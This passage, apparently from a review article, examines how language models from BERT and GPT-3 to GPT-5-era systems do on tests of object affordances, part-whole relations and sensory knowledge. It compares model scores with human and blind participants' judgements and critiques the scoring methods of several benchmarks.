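The results for the towel were reversed. RoBERTa's surprisal and one of BERT's cosines separated the towel from the shirt, while GPT-3 showed no reliable difference between them. Jones and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may use deeper cues than how often words occur together. That may be so, but a test with only 18 scenarios can easily miss a real difference. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for BERT's failure on the shirt and the glasses.

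Next, they compared the models with people. They recruited 142 students to rate how sensible the sentences were on the original scale, and kept the ratings of 123. This time each student saw only one version of each scenario, so nobody could compare the shirt with the glasses. The ratings followed the same order as in 2000.

GPT-3's surprisal for the object was the best predictor of these ratings, accounting for 13% of the variation in them (R² = .13). The condition itself, whether the use was afforded or nonafforded, accounted for 34%. Jones and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 captured about a third of the effect of affordances on people. The share may be smaller, because surprisal may account for some variation that the condition does not. Their test statistic for how much the condition improved the predictions was 45.7 without GPT-3's surprisal and 36.8 with it.

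However, the comparison was hard for GPT-3. Glenberg and Robertson wrote the sentences so that people would find one version sensible and the other not, so the condition predicts people's judgments almost by design. Surprisal instead reflects how likely a writer is to use a particular word next. Erik could dry his feet with a shirt, a sock, a blanket or a handful of grass, and the model has to divide its probability among all of these. It may give "shirt" a low probability even if it contains the information that a shirt would work. The .13 is therefore good evidence that people do not judge sentences by word probabilities alone, but it is only a minimum for what GPT-3 had learned about shirts.

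Jones and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the gap. One is scale, in which case models with more parameters and more training text will keep closing it. Of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3, only GPT-3 showed any sensitivity, and it had about 500 times as many parameters as BERT. RoBERTa had the same number of parameters as BERT and trained on about nine times as much text, but showed none.

The other reading is that people draw on bodily experience that the models lack. Glenberg defended this view at a workshop described in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), where he and Jones presented the tests. He argued that people simulate the sight and movement of fanning a fire with a map, while a model has only word statistics. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 also lacked other things that might explain the gap, such as innate concepts or a way to reason deliberately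 before answering. They suggest testing whether people rely on their bodies here through experiments such as limiting someone's experience of an object or keeping the relevant brain systems busy while the person reads.

GPT-3's training text may also have included these uses. Jones and colleagues thought this unlikely for uses such as pressing a skirt with a warm thermos. They suggested that a model would have to rely on similarities in how people write about warm thermoses and irons. But Glenberg and Robertson had published examples of their materials more than twenty years earlier, and GPT-3's training text could have included them. Training on those sentences alone would not give the model the answers, because the workable and unworkable versions appear side by side. An article discussing which version makes sense would help more.

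In April 2023, Glenberg and Jones reported in The Conversation that GPT-3 had preferred a stone to a paper map for fanning coals, a hairpin to a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt, and a hamburger bun to a paper sandwich wrapper for covering someone's hair. So GPT-3's better average in 2022 still included some absurd choices. GPT-4 answered all three questions correctly. Glenberg and Jones note that it was larger, had trained on images as well as text, and might have learned from earlier exposure to the questions. Any of these could explain the improvement.

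Glenberg and Jones then invented a new question, and GPT-4 wrongly answered that a cup with the bottom cut off would hold water better than a lightbulb with the bottom cut off. The question is clever because the cut ruins the cup but turns the bulb into a small glass bowl. It is also slightly unfair, because which end of a lightbulb is the bottom depends on how one holds it. Glenberg and Jones argued that people could keep constructing examples like this. To find out how often models fail on them, someone had to write a set of them and give the same questions to people.

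### Everyday actions in ordinary sentences

Adak, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *TEXT2AFFORD*, built a much larger test from sentences that people had written for another purpose. They chose 2,368 pairs of a sentence and an object, and asked whether a person could perform each of 15 actions on the object, including grasping, lifting, throwing, pushing, sitting on, pouring from and writing with it. Three trained annotators answered every question. The sentence matters because the same word may name different things. In their example, a person can roll an apple picked from a tree but not an apple logo.

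ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) scored 41% without examples and 44% with five, Falcon 40B scored 43% and 47%, and Llama 3 8B scored 36% and 43%. Three people with no training in the task averaged 88% on a sample. Adak and colleagues also gave vision-language models pictures to go with the sentences. The best of those that answered in words scored 45% without examples and 53% with them.

These percentages make the models look worse than they were. A model got credit for an action that applied to an object only if it scored that action above every action that did not apply. When a model answers yes or no, one wrong "yes" removes all its credit for that object. On average about two of the 15 actions applied, which leaves about 13 chances to make that mistake. A model that recognised every correct action and answered each of the 13 others correctly 95% of the time would score about 51% (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51), assuming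 independent errors. The 88% for people seems to be the share of their judgements that were correct, so it is probably not comparable with the models' scores.

The same problem affects the comparison between BERT and the far larger GPT-3.5. After training on 124 examples, BERT scored 58%, well above GPT-3.5. Adak and colleagues conclude that such training is essential even for the most advanced models. But BERT gave each action a graded score, so it only had to rank the actions correctly and could not lose all credit through a tie.

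They also report that the models are particularly limited on uncommon affordances, but their data are not well suited to showing this. Lifting applied to 851 of the objects and writing to only three, and the overall scores combine common and uncommon actions. Some of the errors they describe also involve ordinary things. One model's top choice for "table salt" was sitting on it, presumably because of the word "table", and for a window sill it chose looking through it.

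People did not always agree on the answers either. Some annotators asked whether throwing applied to kittens, since a person could throw one but should not. Agreement was low for watching, sitting on and typing on. ChatGPT tended to make more errors on objects the annotators disagreed about (a correlation of −.58 for the most frequent objects), so some of its failures came from unclear questions. *TEXT2AFFORD* is a useful test of whether models can identify what people can ordinarily do with things, but few of its questions concern a novel use.

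### Choosing unconventional tools

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote new problems that could not have appeared in the models' training data. In each problem, the solver must choose a substitute for the usual tool, such as a table tennis racket for digging a hole in sand. In the main comparison, reported in their conference paper *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a hundred people chose correctly 85.8% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 38.7%. GPT-4o scored 85.0% when prompted to reason step by step before answering.

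These questions resemble ones that LSA failed and GPT-3 only partly managed, but GPT-4o did as well as people. The result counts against the idea that a model needs a body to choose a workable object, but it doesn't show that text is enough, because GPT-4o was also trained on images. The step-by-step reasoning matters too, because Jones and colleagues thought GPT-3 might lack deliberate reasoning, among other things. In a second experiment, Gjerde and colleagues added more objects to choose from. People and models both scored lower, though GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also accepts images, stayed well above chance.

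Using an object for a new purpose requires choosing the right part of it as well as the right object. Someone who opens a taped box with a key, for example, has to use the tip, not the round end. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this with about 14,000 household problems. For each one, the model received a written description of the problem and of every object in the room, including the shape, material and condition of each part. It had to name an object, the part to use, and how to use it. The table shows results for five of the ten models.

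| Model | Accepts images | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | yes | 52% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 36% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | no | 62% | 26% |
| Llama 3 70B | no | 55% | 22% |
| Qwen3-4B | no | 53% | 19% |

The ten models averaged 51% for the object and 19% for the object and part together. Qian and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise a useful object but fail to find the part that makes it useful. They also think creative tool use is a separate skill from general reasoning, because GPT-5.2 did worse than Qwen3-32B.

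The answer key is a more likely explanation for at least some of this. GPT-5.2 generated the descriptions, uses and problems, yet its answers matched the key on only 18% of the problems, slightly fewer than those of Qwen3-4B, a very small model. One would expect this if many of the problems had several good answers. Qian and colleagues tried to prevent that by having a language model look for better solutions. If another part of the same object would work better, they replaced the intended use with a different one, and if another object would, they left that object out of the room. But the same kind of system that was being tested then decided which solutions were better. When the two models did pick the intended part, another language model rated the feasibility of GPT-5.2's proposed actions at 4.4 out of 5 and of Qwen3-4B's at 3.0. That difference fits better with what people know about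 the two models.

One finding does fit the prediction from the octopus story. Models did worse when the intended use resembled few others in the collection, or when GPT-5.2 had rated it as less natural. But awkward uses are also the most likely to have a sensible alternative that the answer key counts as wrong, so the key may account for part of the decline. Testing people on the same problems would help to settle this.

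*AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hides the object's name, because a model that knows the object is a knife can recall that knives cut without considering the blade. The model is given eight possible affordances, such as "pierce through" or "conduct heat", and has to work out which one the hidden object has. It may ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface. Another language model answers them from a list of the object's properties, and its answers agreed with human labels on 93% of a checked sample.

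Five people who played a subset of the games won 64% of them. The best of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won 46%, and GPT-5 won 36%. Eight smaller open models won between 15% and 27%, while guessing immediately would win about one game in eight. When the experimenters revealed the object's name and asked for the affordance directly, the models they tested this way got 55% to 76% right on a set of 295 games. So the models relied heavily on names. This fits the distributional account, since uses appear in text with names far more often than with lists of properties.

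The models seldom worked out what the object was, but they could still make some progress. GPT-5 could name the object in only 9% of the games it had won, so it had usually found the affordance without identifying the object first. Jiang and colleagues also changed the properties in 30 games, for example by making a blade soft and flexible, so that the usual answer became wrong. The four models they tested chose the old answer in at most 17% of these games, and two of them never did. The sample is small, but these games test the link between properties and actions, on which BERT did so badly in 2019.

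The models did best when one property was enough to determine the answer. The average success rate was 55% for conducting heat, which a model can infer from "metal". It was 11% for hanging from above, which may depend on a hook, a ring or a strap, and 4% for sinking in water, which depends on the material, any hollow space inside, and whether the object soaks up water.

Some of the gap between the models and people comes from how the models play the game. After about five questions, the models' questions did little to narrow the options. In one game where the hidden object was a knife, a model had enough information to identify it by its third question but used all twenty. A simple program that always asked the question that best narrowed the eight options won 51% of games in under five questions, more than any language model. The program had example objects for every affordance, so its task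 was different, but its score suggests that better questioning alone would help the models.

Jiang and colleagues then gave the models written rules stating which properties make an action possible. Scores rose by about 18 points on average when there was a rule for the correct affordance, and fell by 25 points when there were rules only for other options. The models may have lacked this knowledge or failed to use it, but a model that favoured any option with a rule attached would produce the same pattern.

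The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still lists physical common sense as a weakness and attributes failures like these largely to the limits of text. The newer tests give only mixed support to that explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had trained on images, led the guessing game, but it was also far larger than most of the models it beat. The text-only Qwen3-32B did best in *CreativityBench*, but the answer key was unreliable. In *Beyond APIs* (2026), even the strongest of 13 vision-language models completed only a small share of tasks that required choosing physical tools from a picture. The models often picked a visible tool with a similar function to the right one, and the study attributes this more to poor knowledge of what tools are for than to poor vision. OpenAI and Google have since replaced their models tested in *CreativityBench* and *AFFORDANCE20Q*, so these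 scores don't reflect their best current systems.

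## Parts and how they fit together, from 2022

A person who knows hammers can name the head and the handle. They also know that the head is part of the hammer and not the reverse, which follows from the meaning of "part of" and holds for any object. And they know that the head is fixed across one end of the handle. Since 2022, researchers have tested language models on all three kinds of knowledge. The models named parts very well but did much worse on the logic of the part-whole relation and on the arrangement of parts, at least when they had to answer in one word.

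### Naming parts and materials

Berland and Charniak had found parts by searching newspapers for set phrases. In *Large Language Models as a Tool for Mining Object Knowledge*, An and Schubert (2024) instead asked a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo about roughly 2,300 manufactured objects. They used two methods. One was a prompt with five worked examples, and the other was a fixed series of questions that led the model from an object to its common types, then to their parts, and then to the material of each part. They wanted materials for each part because these can differ within one object. A violin, for example, is mostly wood, but its strings are gut, nylon or steel. Earlier collections often missed such differences.

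Crowd workers then judged a sample of the results. In the version of the study published in 2025, An and Schubert report that the workers accepted 85% of the parts from the prompt with examples and 80% of those from the series of questions. For materials, the figures were 88% and 89%. Many of the remaining answers came from workers who did not recognise the object or the term. Workers rejected only 6% and 9% of the parts, respectively. Almost half of these rejections were for features that are not really parts, such as the neck opening of a wetsuit, and nearly a third were for optional things, such as the toolboxes on a tow truck. Workers called a part irrelevant to the object, like a headband for a tennis net, in about 1% of all judgements or fewer.

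The lists were also fairly complete. For samples of 20 objects, the series of questions recovered about 94% of the parts in the CSLB norms, while those norms contained only about 60% of the parts that GPT-4 Turbo gave.

But a part's absence from a model's list is only weak evidence that the object lacks it, and the same is true of feature norms. When GPT-4 Turbo listed a part for one type of object but not for another, workers judged that both types had it in 49% of cases for the prompt with examples and 58% for the series of questions.

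In *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, Proietti and Lenci (2025) asked GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, to list the parts of several hundred objects, and checked the answers by hand. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, so its lists do not show what text alone provides. Llama 2 was trained only on text, and 92.9% of the parts it listed were correct, so text alone is evidently enough to learn the names of most parts. GPT-4 listed about 14 parts per object, more than twice as many as Llama 2, and 97.5% of a sample of about 4,000 were correct. Some of the errors came from taking "part" in the wrong sense. For "temple", the models named actual temples, such as Hagia Sophia.

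### Which thing is part of which

The part-whole relation is antisymmetric, meaning that two different things cannot each be part of the other. If a wheel is part of a car, the car is not part of the wheel. Writing P(x, y) for "x is part of y", and taking x and y to be different things,

P(x, y) ⇒ not P(y, x).

Proietti and Lenci chose to test this property because it holds for every kind of part. Logicians also treat the relation as transitive, but transitivity is less dependable in ordinary language. A feather is part of a wing and a wing is part of a bird, so a feather is part of a bird. But few people would call a branch part of a forest, even though a branch is part of a tree and a tree is part of a forest.

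They asked the models about each pair both as a question ("Is the wheel a part of the car?") and as a statement to judge true or false. If a model was right, they gave it the same pair reversed. A model got credit for a pair only if it got both orders right, so one that agreed with everything would get no credit.

GPT-4 passed on 69% of pairs from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts, when they were phrased as questions, and on 66% when they were phrased as statements. For the parts it had listed itself, it passed on 81% as questions and 75% as statements. The chat version of Llama 2 failed on most of the parts it had listed.

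GPT-4 was therefore better at listing parts than at answering questions about the parts it had listed. Proietti and Lenci connect this with the "Generative AI Paradox", a 2023 proposal that generative models are better at producing answers than at understanding them. They also suggest that text may capture only some of the part-whole relation, because people know it through experience.

Much of the gap may have simpler causes. The 97.5% figure scores single items, while the 81% figure counts a pair only if both answers are correct. A model that answered each question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass on 81% of pairs (0.9² = 0.81). Some of the failures may also be reasonable answers. GPT-4 listed a keyboard drawer as part of a desk, and many desks have one, but "no" is a fair answer to "Is a keyboard drawer part of the desk?" An and Schubert's workers rejected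 optional parts for the same reason.

Text also helps a model more with listing an object's parts than with answering questions that reverse part and whole. Manuals and catalogues list parts, but hardly anyone writes that a car is not part of a wheel, because nobody would think it was. To reject the reversed statement, a model has to generalise from many pairs in the right order, and it can't reason through this in a one-word answer.

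Models can also be more accurate when checking an answer than when generating one. In An and Schubert's study, GPT-4 Turbo listed an "open-end adjustable spanner" as a type of adjustable spanner, but noted in answer to a follow-up question that open-end spanners are not adjustable. Still, these explanations do not fully account for the models' errors. Proietti and Lenci did not give people the same questions, but almost anyone would know that a car is not part of a wheel.

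### Looking for the relation inside the models

A question also tests whether a model can follow instructions, so Proietti and Lenci instead compared the probabilities that Llama 2 gave to whole sentences. The model passed if it gave "The wheel is a part of the car" a higher probability than "The car is a part of the wheel". The basic and chat versions both passed about 75% of the time. For unrelated objects, such as a zebra and a table, neither order should be more likely, and both versions scored close to 50%. The chat version had failed most of the questions about its own parts, so it probably contained more information than its answers revealed. But this test is also easier, since random guessing would pass half the time.

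The models could not have reached 75% by following usual word order. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, found that sentences generally mention a whole before its parts, which here would favour the false sentence. However, "part of the car" may be a likelier phrase than "part of the wheel", whatever comes before it. The zebra and the table do not rule this out, because both are whole objects. It would help to know whether Llama 2 also prefers "The sleeve is a part of the car" to "The car is a part of the sleeve".

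Proietti and Lenci then looked for the relation in Llama 2's fixed embeddings, the vectors it has for each word before it processes a sentence. Older embeddings had done poorly on part-whole analogies, but the new test used many more pairs. If v is a word's vector, the average step from whole to part over n pairs is

d = (1/n) Σᵢ [v(partᵢ) − v(wholeᵢ)].

They left out one pair at a time, calculated d from the others, and took the dot product of d with the step for the missing pair. A large positive result means the missing pair's step points the same way as the rest. Random pairs gave results around zero. Of the 1,742 real pairs, about 70% gave results above zero, but only 10% to 14% exceeded the highest result for any random pair.

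The steps were much more consistent within one class of objects. Vehicle pairs averaged 33 along a direction calculated from vehicles, and between −2 and −1 along the directions for mammals, buildings and birds. Proietti and Lenci conclude that the embeddings have separate directions for the parts of vehicles, birds and so on, but no general part-whole direction.

Even the separate directions may have little to do with parts. The 51 vehicle pairs came from only seven vehicles, and every step subtracts the vector of one of them. Since those vectors are similar, the steps would point in partly similar directions even with random words in place of the parts. Proietti and Lenci think that similarity between the wholes accounts for most of the pattern.

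A model could also represent the relation without using one direction for it, as Sommerauer and Fokkens pointed out about older vectors. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, tried a classifier that allows for this. It scores two words with vectors a and b for a relation r as

score = aᵀWᵣb,

where Wᵣ is a table of learned weights, one for every combination of a number in a with a number in b. The step from "car" to "wheel" therefore need not be parallel to the step from "bird" to "wing".

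They took the vectors from the last layer of several models as these processed real sentences, and tested the classifier only on words that were not in its training data. It had to choose between "unrelated" and six relations, counting whole-to-part and part-to-whole separately. With vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model from 2024, the classifier's F1 was .27 higher in one direction and .21 higher in the other than that of a classifier trained on random vectors. When it had to be right in both orders, its advantage fell to 7 percentage points. For fastText, which has one fixed vector per word like word2vec, this advantage was 3 or 4 points.

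Cao and colleagues see these results as possible evidence against the view that a word's meaning can be learned purely from its distribution, but the evidence is not strong. The classifier probably misses much of what the vectors contain, because it scored only .10 for synonyms with Llama 3.1, and text-based models have been finding synonyms since LSA. It also had only about 350 pairs of meanings for each direction of the part-whole relation.

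### Definitions without names

Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, tested newer models, accessed in July 2026. They replaced each word with its WordNet definition and left out pairs whose definitions gave away the word. A model might get definitions of a wheel and a car, in that order and without either name, and have to reply with a single digit for one of five relations. It then got the definitions in reverse order, and scored only if both answers were right.

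The researchers used definitions in English, Greek, Romanian, Turkish and Japanese. Of the 3,069 pairs, 659 linked a part to its whole, and most of the others linked a kind of thing to its category, as with "robin" and "bird". The table gives average F1 scores for five of the 17 models and for a small neural network trained on labelled pairs of definitions.

| System | Kind and category, no examples | Part and whole, no examples | Part and whole, five examples |
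|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | .68 | .18 | .20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .72 | .01 | .01 |
| Gemma 4 31B | .71 | .04 | .06 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | .60 | .02 | .17 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | .15 | .16 | .15 |
| Trained network | .49 | .31 | .31 |

The 17 models answered correctly in both orders for only 3% or 4% of the part-whole pairs. When a model's two answers were consistent with each other but wrong, it had most often treated the part and the whole as a kind and its category. Cao and colleagues conclude that the models have limited knowledge of these relations and of their direction.

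This test is much harder than the ConceptNet pairs, 69% of which GPT-4 passed, so the scores do not show that models have got worse since then. The models were given no names and no chance to reason, and nobody has measured how well people would do. Aya Expanse 8B, a small model from 2024, came close to GPT-5.6 Terra on parts, so the scores may depend a good deal on how readily a model uses each of the five labels. The small network had an advantage because it had learned from labelled examples how WordNet separates parts from kinds. Its score still shows that the definitions contain some of the necessary information, which the language models did not use in their one-digit answers. Models had also relied heavily on names in Jiang and colleagues' guessing game about affordances.

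### How the parts are arranged

Someone could list every part of an egg without knowing that the shell is on the outside. Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, tested whether language models know how such parts fit together, using a dataset called ParRoT. It covers 100 things familiar to a child, such as an egg, a tree and a flashlight. Three crowd workers sketched each thing as a diagram, with circles for the parts and arrows for relations such as "above", "inside", "surrounds", "next to" and "requires".

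Gu and colleagues then derived more statements from the sketches. For example, if a worker had put a tree's trunk above its roots, they added a true statement that the roots are below the trunk and a false one that the roots are above it. This turned 2,752 sketched relations into 11,720 statements, 6,894 true and 4,826 false.

In December 2022, they asked two text-only models to judge whether the statements were true. GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) judged 53.8% of them correctly, and Macaw, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, judged 59.5% correctly. Answering "true" every time would have scored 58.8%. GPT-3 answered "false" to the statement that a tree's trunk is above its roots and "true" to the statement that the trunk surrounds the roots. It also answered "true" both to the statement that an egg's shell surrounds the yolk and to the statement that the yolk surrounds the shell.

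The sketches are unlikely to be the problem. Workers contradicted one another on less than 1% of the statements, such as whether a guitar's neck is part of the fingerboard or the other way round. On the 508 statements that followed from all three workers' sketches, the models scored only one or two points higher.

The models' answers also conflicted with each other. Gu and colleagues asked about every relation between each pair of parts in each thing and counted how often the answers broke four simple rules. The table gives the number of times the model's answers broke a rule as a percentage of the cases in which that rule applied.

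| Rule | GPT-3 | Macaw |
|---|---|---|
| If A is next to B, then B is next to A | 66% | 30% |
| If A surrounds B, then B does not surround A | 23% | 65% |
| If A is above B, then B is below A | 71% | 34% |
| If A is inside B and B is inside C, then A is inside C | 32% | 10% |

These figures depend partly on how often each model answered "true". GPT-3 did so for 13% of all the statements and Macaw for 58%. A model that seldom answers "true" will seldom accept both orders of "surrounds", but it will often accept one order of "next to" and reject the other. Even so, when the models had accepted a statement, they were more likely than usual to accept its reverse (23% against 13% overall for GPT-3, and 65% against 58% for Macaw). They seem to have learned that "surrounds" goes with eggshells and yolks, but to have learned much less about which one surrounds the other.

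### Repairing the answers with rules

Gu and colleagues used the conflicts to improve the answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives a probability of 0.8 to "the shell surrounds the yolk" and 0.6 to "the yolk surrounds the shell". Separately, both would count as true, but the second rule doesn't allow both. The method keeps the first statement and drops the second, because that departs less from the model's probabilities. "The yolk is surrounded by the shell" must then be true as well, even if the model had rated it false.

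Each such choice affects others, because the same parts appear in many statements. Gu and colleagues therefore used a constraint solver, a program that searches for the combination of answers that breaks no rule and best matches the model's confidence in each answer. This required no further training of the models and raised accuracy from 53.8% to 70.3% for GPT-3 and from 59.5% to 79.3% for Macaw.

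The solver had some advantage because Gu and colleagues had used the same kinds of rules to produce the correct answers. But the rules do not mention eggs or trees, so they could show that two statements conflicted, while only the models' probabilities could indicate which one to reject. Consistency alone would not have been enough, since answering "false" to everything breaks none of the rules and scores 41%. The two models had therefore learned more from text about how objects fit together than their separate answers showed.

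A bias towards "false" probably explains part of GPT-3's low score. GPT-3 answered "true" 13% of the time, but this is weak evidence of bias because most possible relations between two parts are false. The statements with "next to" and "directly connected to" are better evidence. These relations hold in both directions, so the rules could add only true statements, and every such statement in the scored set is true. GPT-3 did far worse than chance on them, so it must have answered "false" to most. Macaw got about 70% right.

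There are about 2,000 of these statements, and the rest of the set is split almost evenly between true and false. If GPT-3 judged a quarter of the 2,000 correctly, it must have judged roughly 60% of the others correctly, compared with roughly 57% for Macaw. On this estimate, GPT-3's bias explains why it came second to Macaw, but not the poor result on relations such as "above" and "surrounds", where guessing would score about 50%.

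Gu and colleagues suggest that the models did badly because text often leaves out such facts. Both models did better on "part of", which people are more likely to state, than on "above", "below" and "behind", which supports this explanation. They also point out that a true statement and a false one may differ by a single word, as in "the leaves are above the roots" and "the leaves are below the roots". This is difficult for a model that learns a word's meaning from the words around it, because "above" and "below" can replace each other in many sentences.

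### Putting described parts together

ParRoT required models from 2022 to answer "true" or "false" immediately. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, tested newer models that can write out many steps of reasoning before they answer. The model reads instructions for building a figure and must say what the figure looks like. In one item, the model is told to imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom centre. The result looks like an umbrella, with the D as its canopy and the J as its handle. Psychologists devised the task in 1989 to study mental images, and McCarty and Morales added 48 new items that could not have been in the models' training data.

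A hundred people averaged 2.85 out of 5. OpenAI's o3 averaged 3.13, GPT-5 averaged 3.35, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.65, all significantly better than people. GPT-5's average fell to 2.04 with the least reasoning its settings allowed. This large drop is a reason not to treat one-word tests as a measure of everything a model knows about how parts fit together.

It is less clear whether text alone would be enough, because the models that beat people had also trained on images. None of the open models did as well as people, and the text-only Qwen 3 had the lowest score, at 1.58. Its vision-language counterpart, Qwen 3 VL, scored 1.99, but the difference was not significant. Having o3 generate a picture at each step lowered its average to 2.77. McCarty and Morales think the successful models may be solving the task with something closer to descriptions than to pictures.

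The task uses flat letters and simple shapes, so success on it may not extend to solid objects. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) cites results from 2025 in which models with strong reasoning abilities still fell well short on visual tasks that people find trivial, such as rotating a three-dimensional shape.

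## Matching human ratings of how objects look, feel and are handled, from 2019

People blind from birth have learned about colour almost entirely from what others say, and few of them have felt an elephant. Studying what they know about such things therefore tests how much language can teach people without sight. John Locke expected it to teach little. He thought a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow and still suppose that "yellow" named the flower's texture.

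In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put both in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' shares.

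| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | One sighted person with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | .81 | .60 | .46 | .11 |
| Skin texture | .77 | .74 | .44 | .17 |
| Colour | .35 | .53 | .12 | .47 |

The last column is high when sighted people used few different words to label their piles and agreed on them. Blind people did worst on colour, although it was by far the easiest to describe. They should have done best on it if they mainly remembered descriptions such as "elephants are grey". Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings. The blind participants treated bats as having the skin of mammals and the shape of birds.

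Such inferences are less useful for distinguishing animals of the same broad kind. When participants sorted animals by skin, only the sighted put the hippo, rhino, elephant and pig together in a separate pile. Blind and sighted participants both ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that only the sighted ranked bears as larger than cows.

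Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied the same year, in the letter *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, that word statistics also carry some of this knowledge. Griffin, Wahab and Newell (2013) had already proposed, in *Distributional Learning of Appearance*, that words for things that look alike tend to occur in similar contexts. If so, a blind person could learn that crows look like pigeons without hearing a description of either. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) disagreed about colour in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition of typical animal colors*.

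It is hard to tell whether a learner guesses an animal's shape and skin from word statistics or by reasoning from its kind, because word vectors also group animals by kind and would lead to many of the same guesses. The bat is a better test because a learner with a single measure of similarity could not group it with mice for its fur and with birds for its wings. A learner with a separate direction for each property, like the one Grand and colleagues found for size, might be able to.

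### What blind people know about the colours of objects

Kim and colleagues studied colour in 2021. The National Eye Institute (2021) reports that their blind participants understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. According to Barratt, the participants could also make such inferences about new objects from the objects' category alone. But in one of the group's studies, only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow and polar bears are white, while all of the sighted participants did. Blind people therefore seem to know more about when colour matters than about what colour particular things are.

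Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and in each pair many colours would serve a purpose for only one object. Both groups gave that object more colours, by about the same margin. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children, and that colours catch a child's attention.

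On average, an individual blind person's answers correlated at .59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with .72 for a sighted person's. GPT-4's answers correlated at about .50 with both blind and sighted people's. On the differences within pairs, GPT-4's answers agreed with the blind group's (.60) but not reliably with the sighted group's (.23). Hauptman and colleagues take this to mean that language contains the information, but people and models learn it in partly different ways.

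The result for GPT-4 is weaker evidence about learning from text alone than it looks. Hauptman and colleagues describe the model as trained exclusively on text, but other researchers cite evidence that it also learned from images. The version Hauptman and colleagues used accepted only text as input, but it could still have been trained on images. GPT-4's explanations don't settle the question either. It said of instruction manuals that "most I've seen" have a base colour and black text, but it presumably picked up this phrase from people's writing.

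The evidence from blind people also has limited bearing on text-only models, because blind people can hear and touch, while these models have no senses. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people used gestures as often as sighted people to represent objects that people handle, but less often for animals. They learn what a hammer is largely by handling it. So these studies show that language can partly make up for one missing sense in people who have the others.

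### Comparing the ratings of models and people

To test many senses at once, researchers can ask a model for the same ratings that people have given. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this with two collections of ratings in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. The first, the Glasgow Norms, contains ratings of 5,553 words by 829 people. They used seven of its scales, including how pleasant, exciting, large and concrete the thing is, and called these non-sensorimotor because none is about a particular sense or movement. In the second, the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 words from 0 to 5 for how strongly they experience the concept through each of six senses, and through actions with each of five parts of the body. The two collections have 4,442 words in common.

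The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all from 2023. ChatGPT's first replies were that it had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked how much humans experience each thing.

They first compared the ratings one scale at a time. GPT-4's correlation with people's average ratings was .93 for pleasantness, .76 for touch and .66 for actions with the hand or arm. They then used representational similarity analysis to test whether a model places the right words close together overall, which comparing single scales does not show.

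The method compares distances between words. Suppose, with invented figures, that people rate a hammer 4 for the hand and 0 for the mouth, a spoon 3 and 3, and a whistle 1 and 4. If rᵢₖ is the rating of word i on scale k, the distance between words i and j is

d(i, j) = √( Σₖ (rᵢₖ − rⱼₖ)² ).

The hammer and the spoon are √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 apart, the hammer and the whistle are 5 apart, and the spoon and the whistle are about 2.2 apart. The model's ratings give a second list of distances, and the final score is the rank correlation between the two lists. A score of 1 means that both lists put the pairs in the same order, from closest to farthest. A model that rated everything one point too high would still score 1, because the distances would not change.

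Xu, Peng and colleagues calculated this score between each model and each individual person. The table gives averages for each company's two models.

| Models | Non-sensorimotor | Sensory | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | .41 | .39 | .19 |
| PaLM and Gemini | .31 | .08 | .09 |

They conclude that agreement falls from non-sensorimotor to sensory features and is minimal for motor ones. But neither company's models clearly show both drops. OpenAI's models did almost as well on the sensory scales as on the non-sensorimotor ones, and much worse only on the motor scales. Google's models did badly on both the sensory and motor scales, and no worse on the motor ones.

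The researchers also tested whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor scales (four models on seven scales), they found no evidence that the model did worse. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

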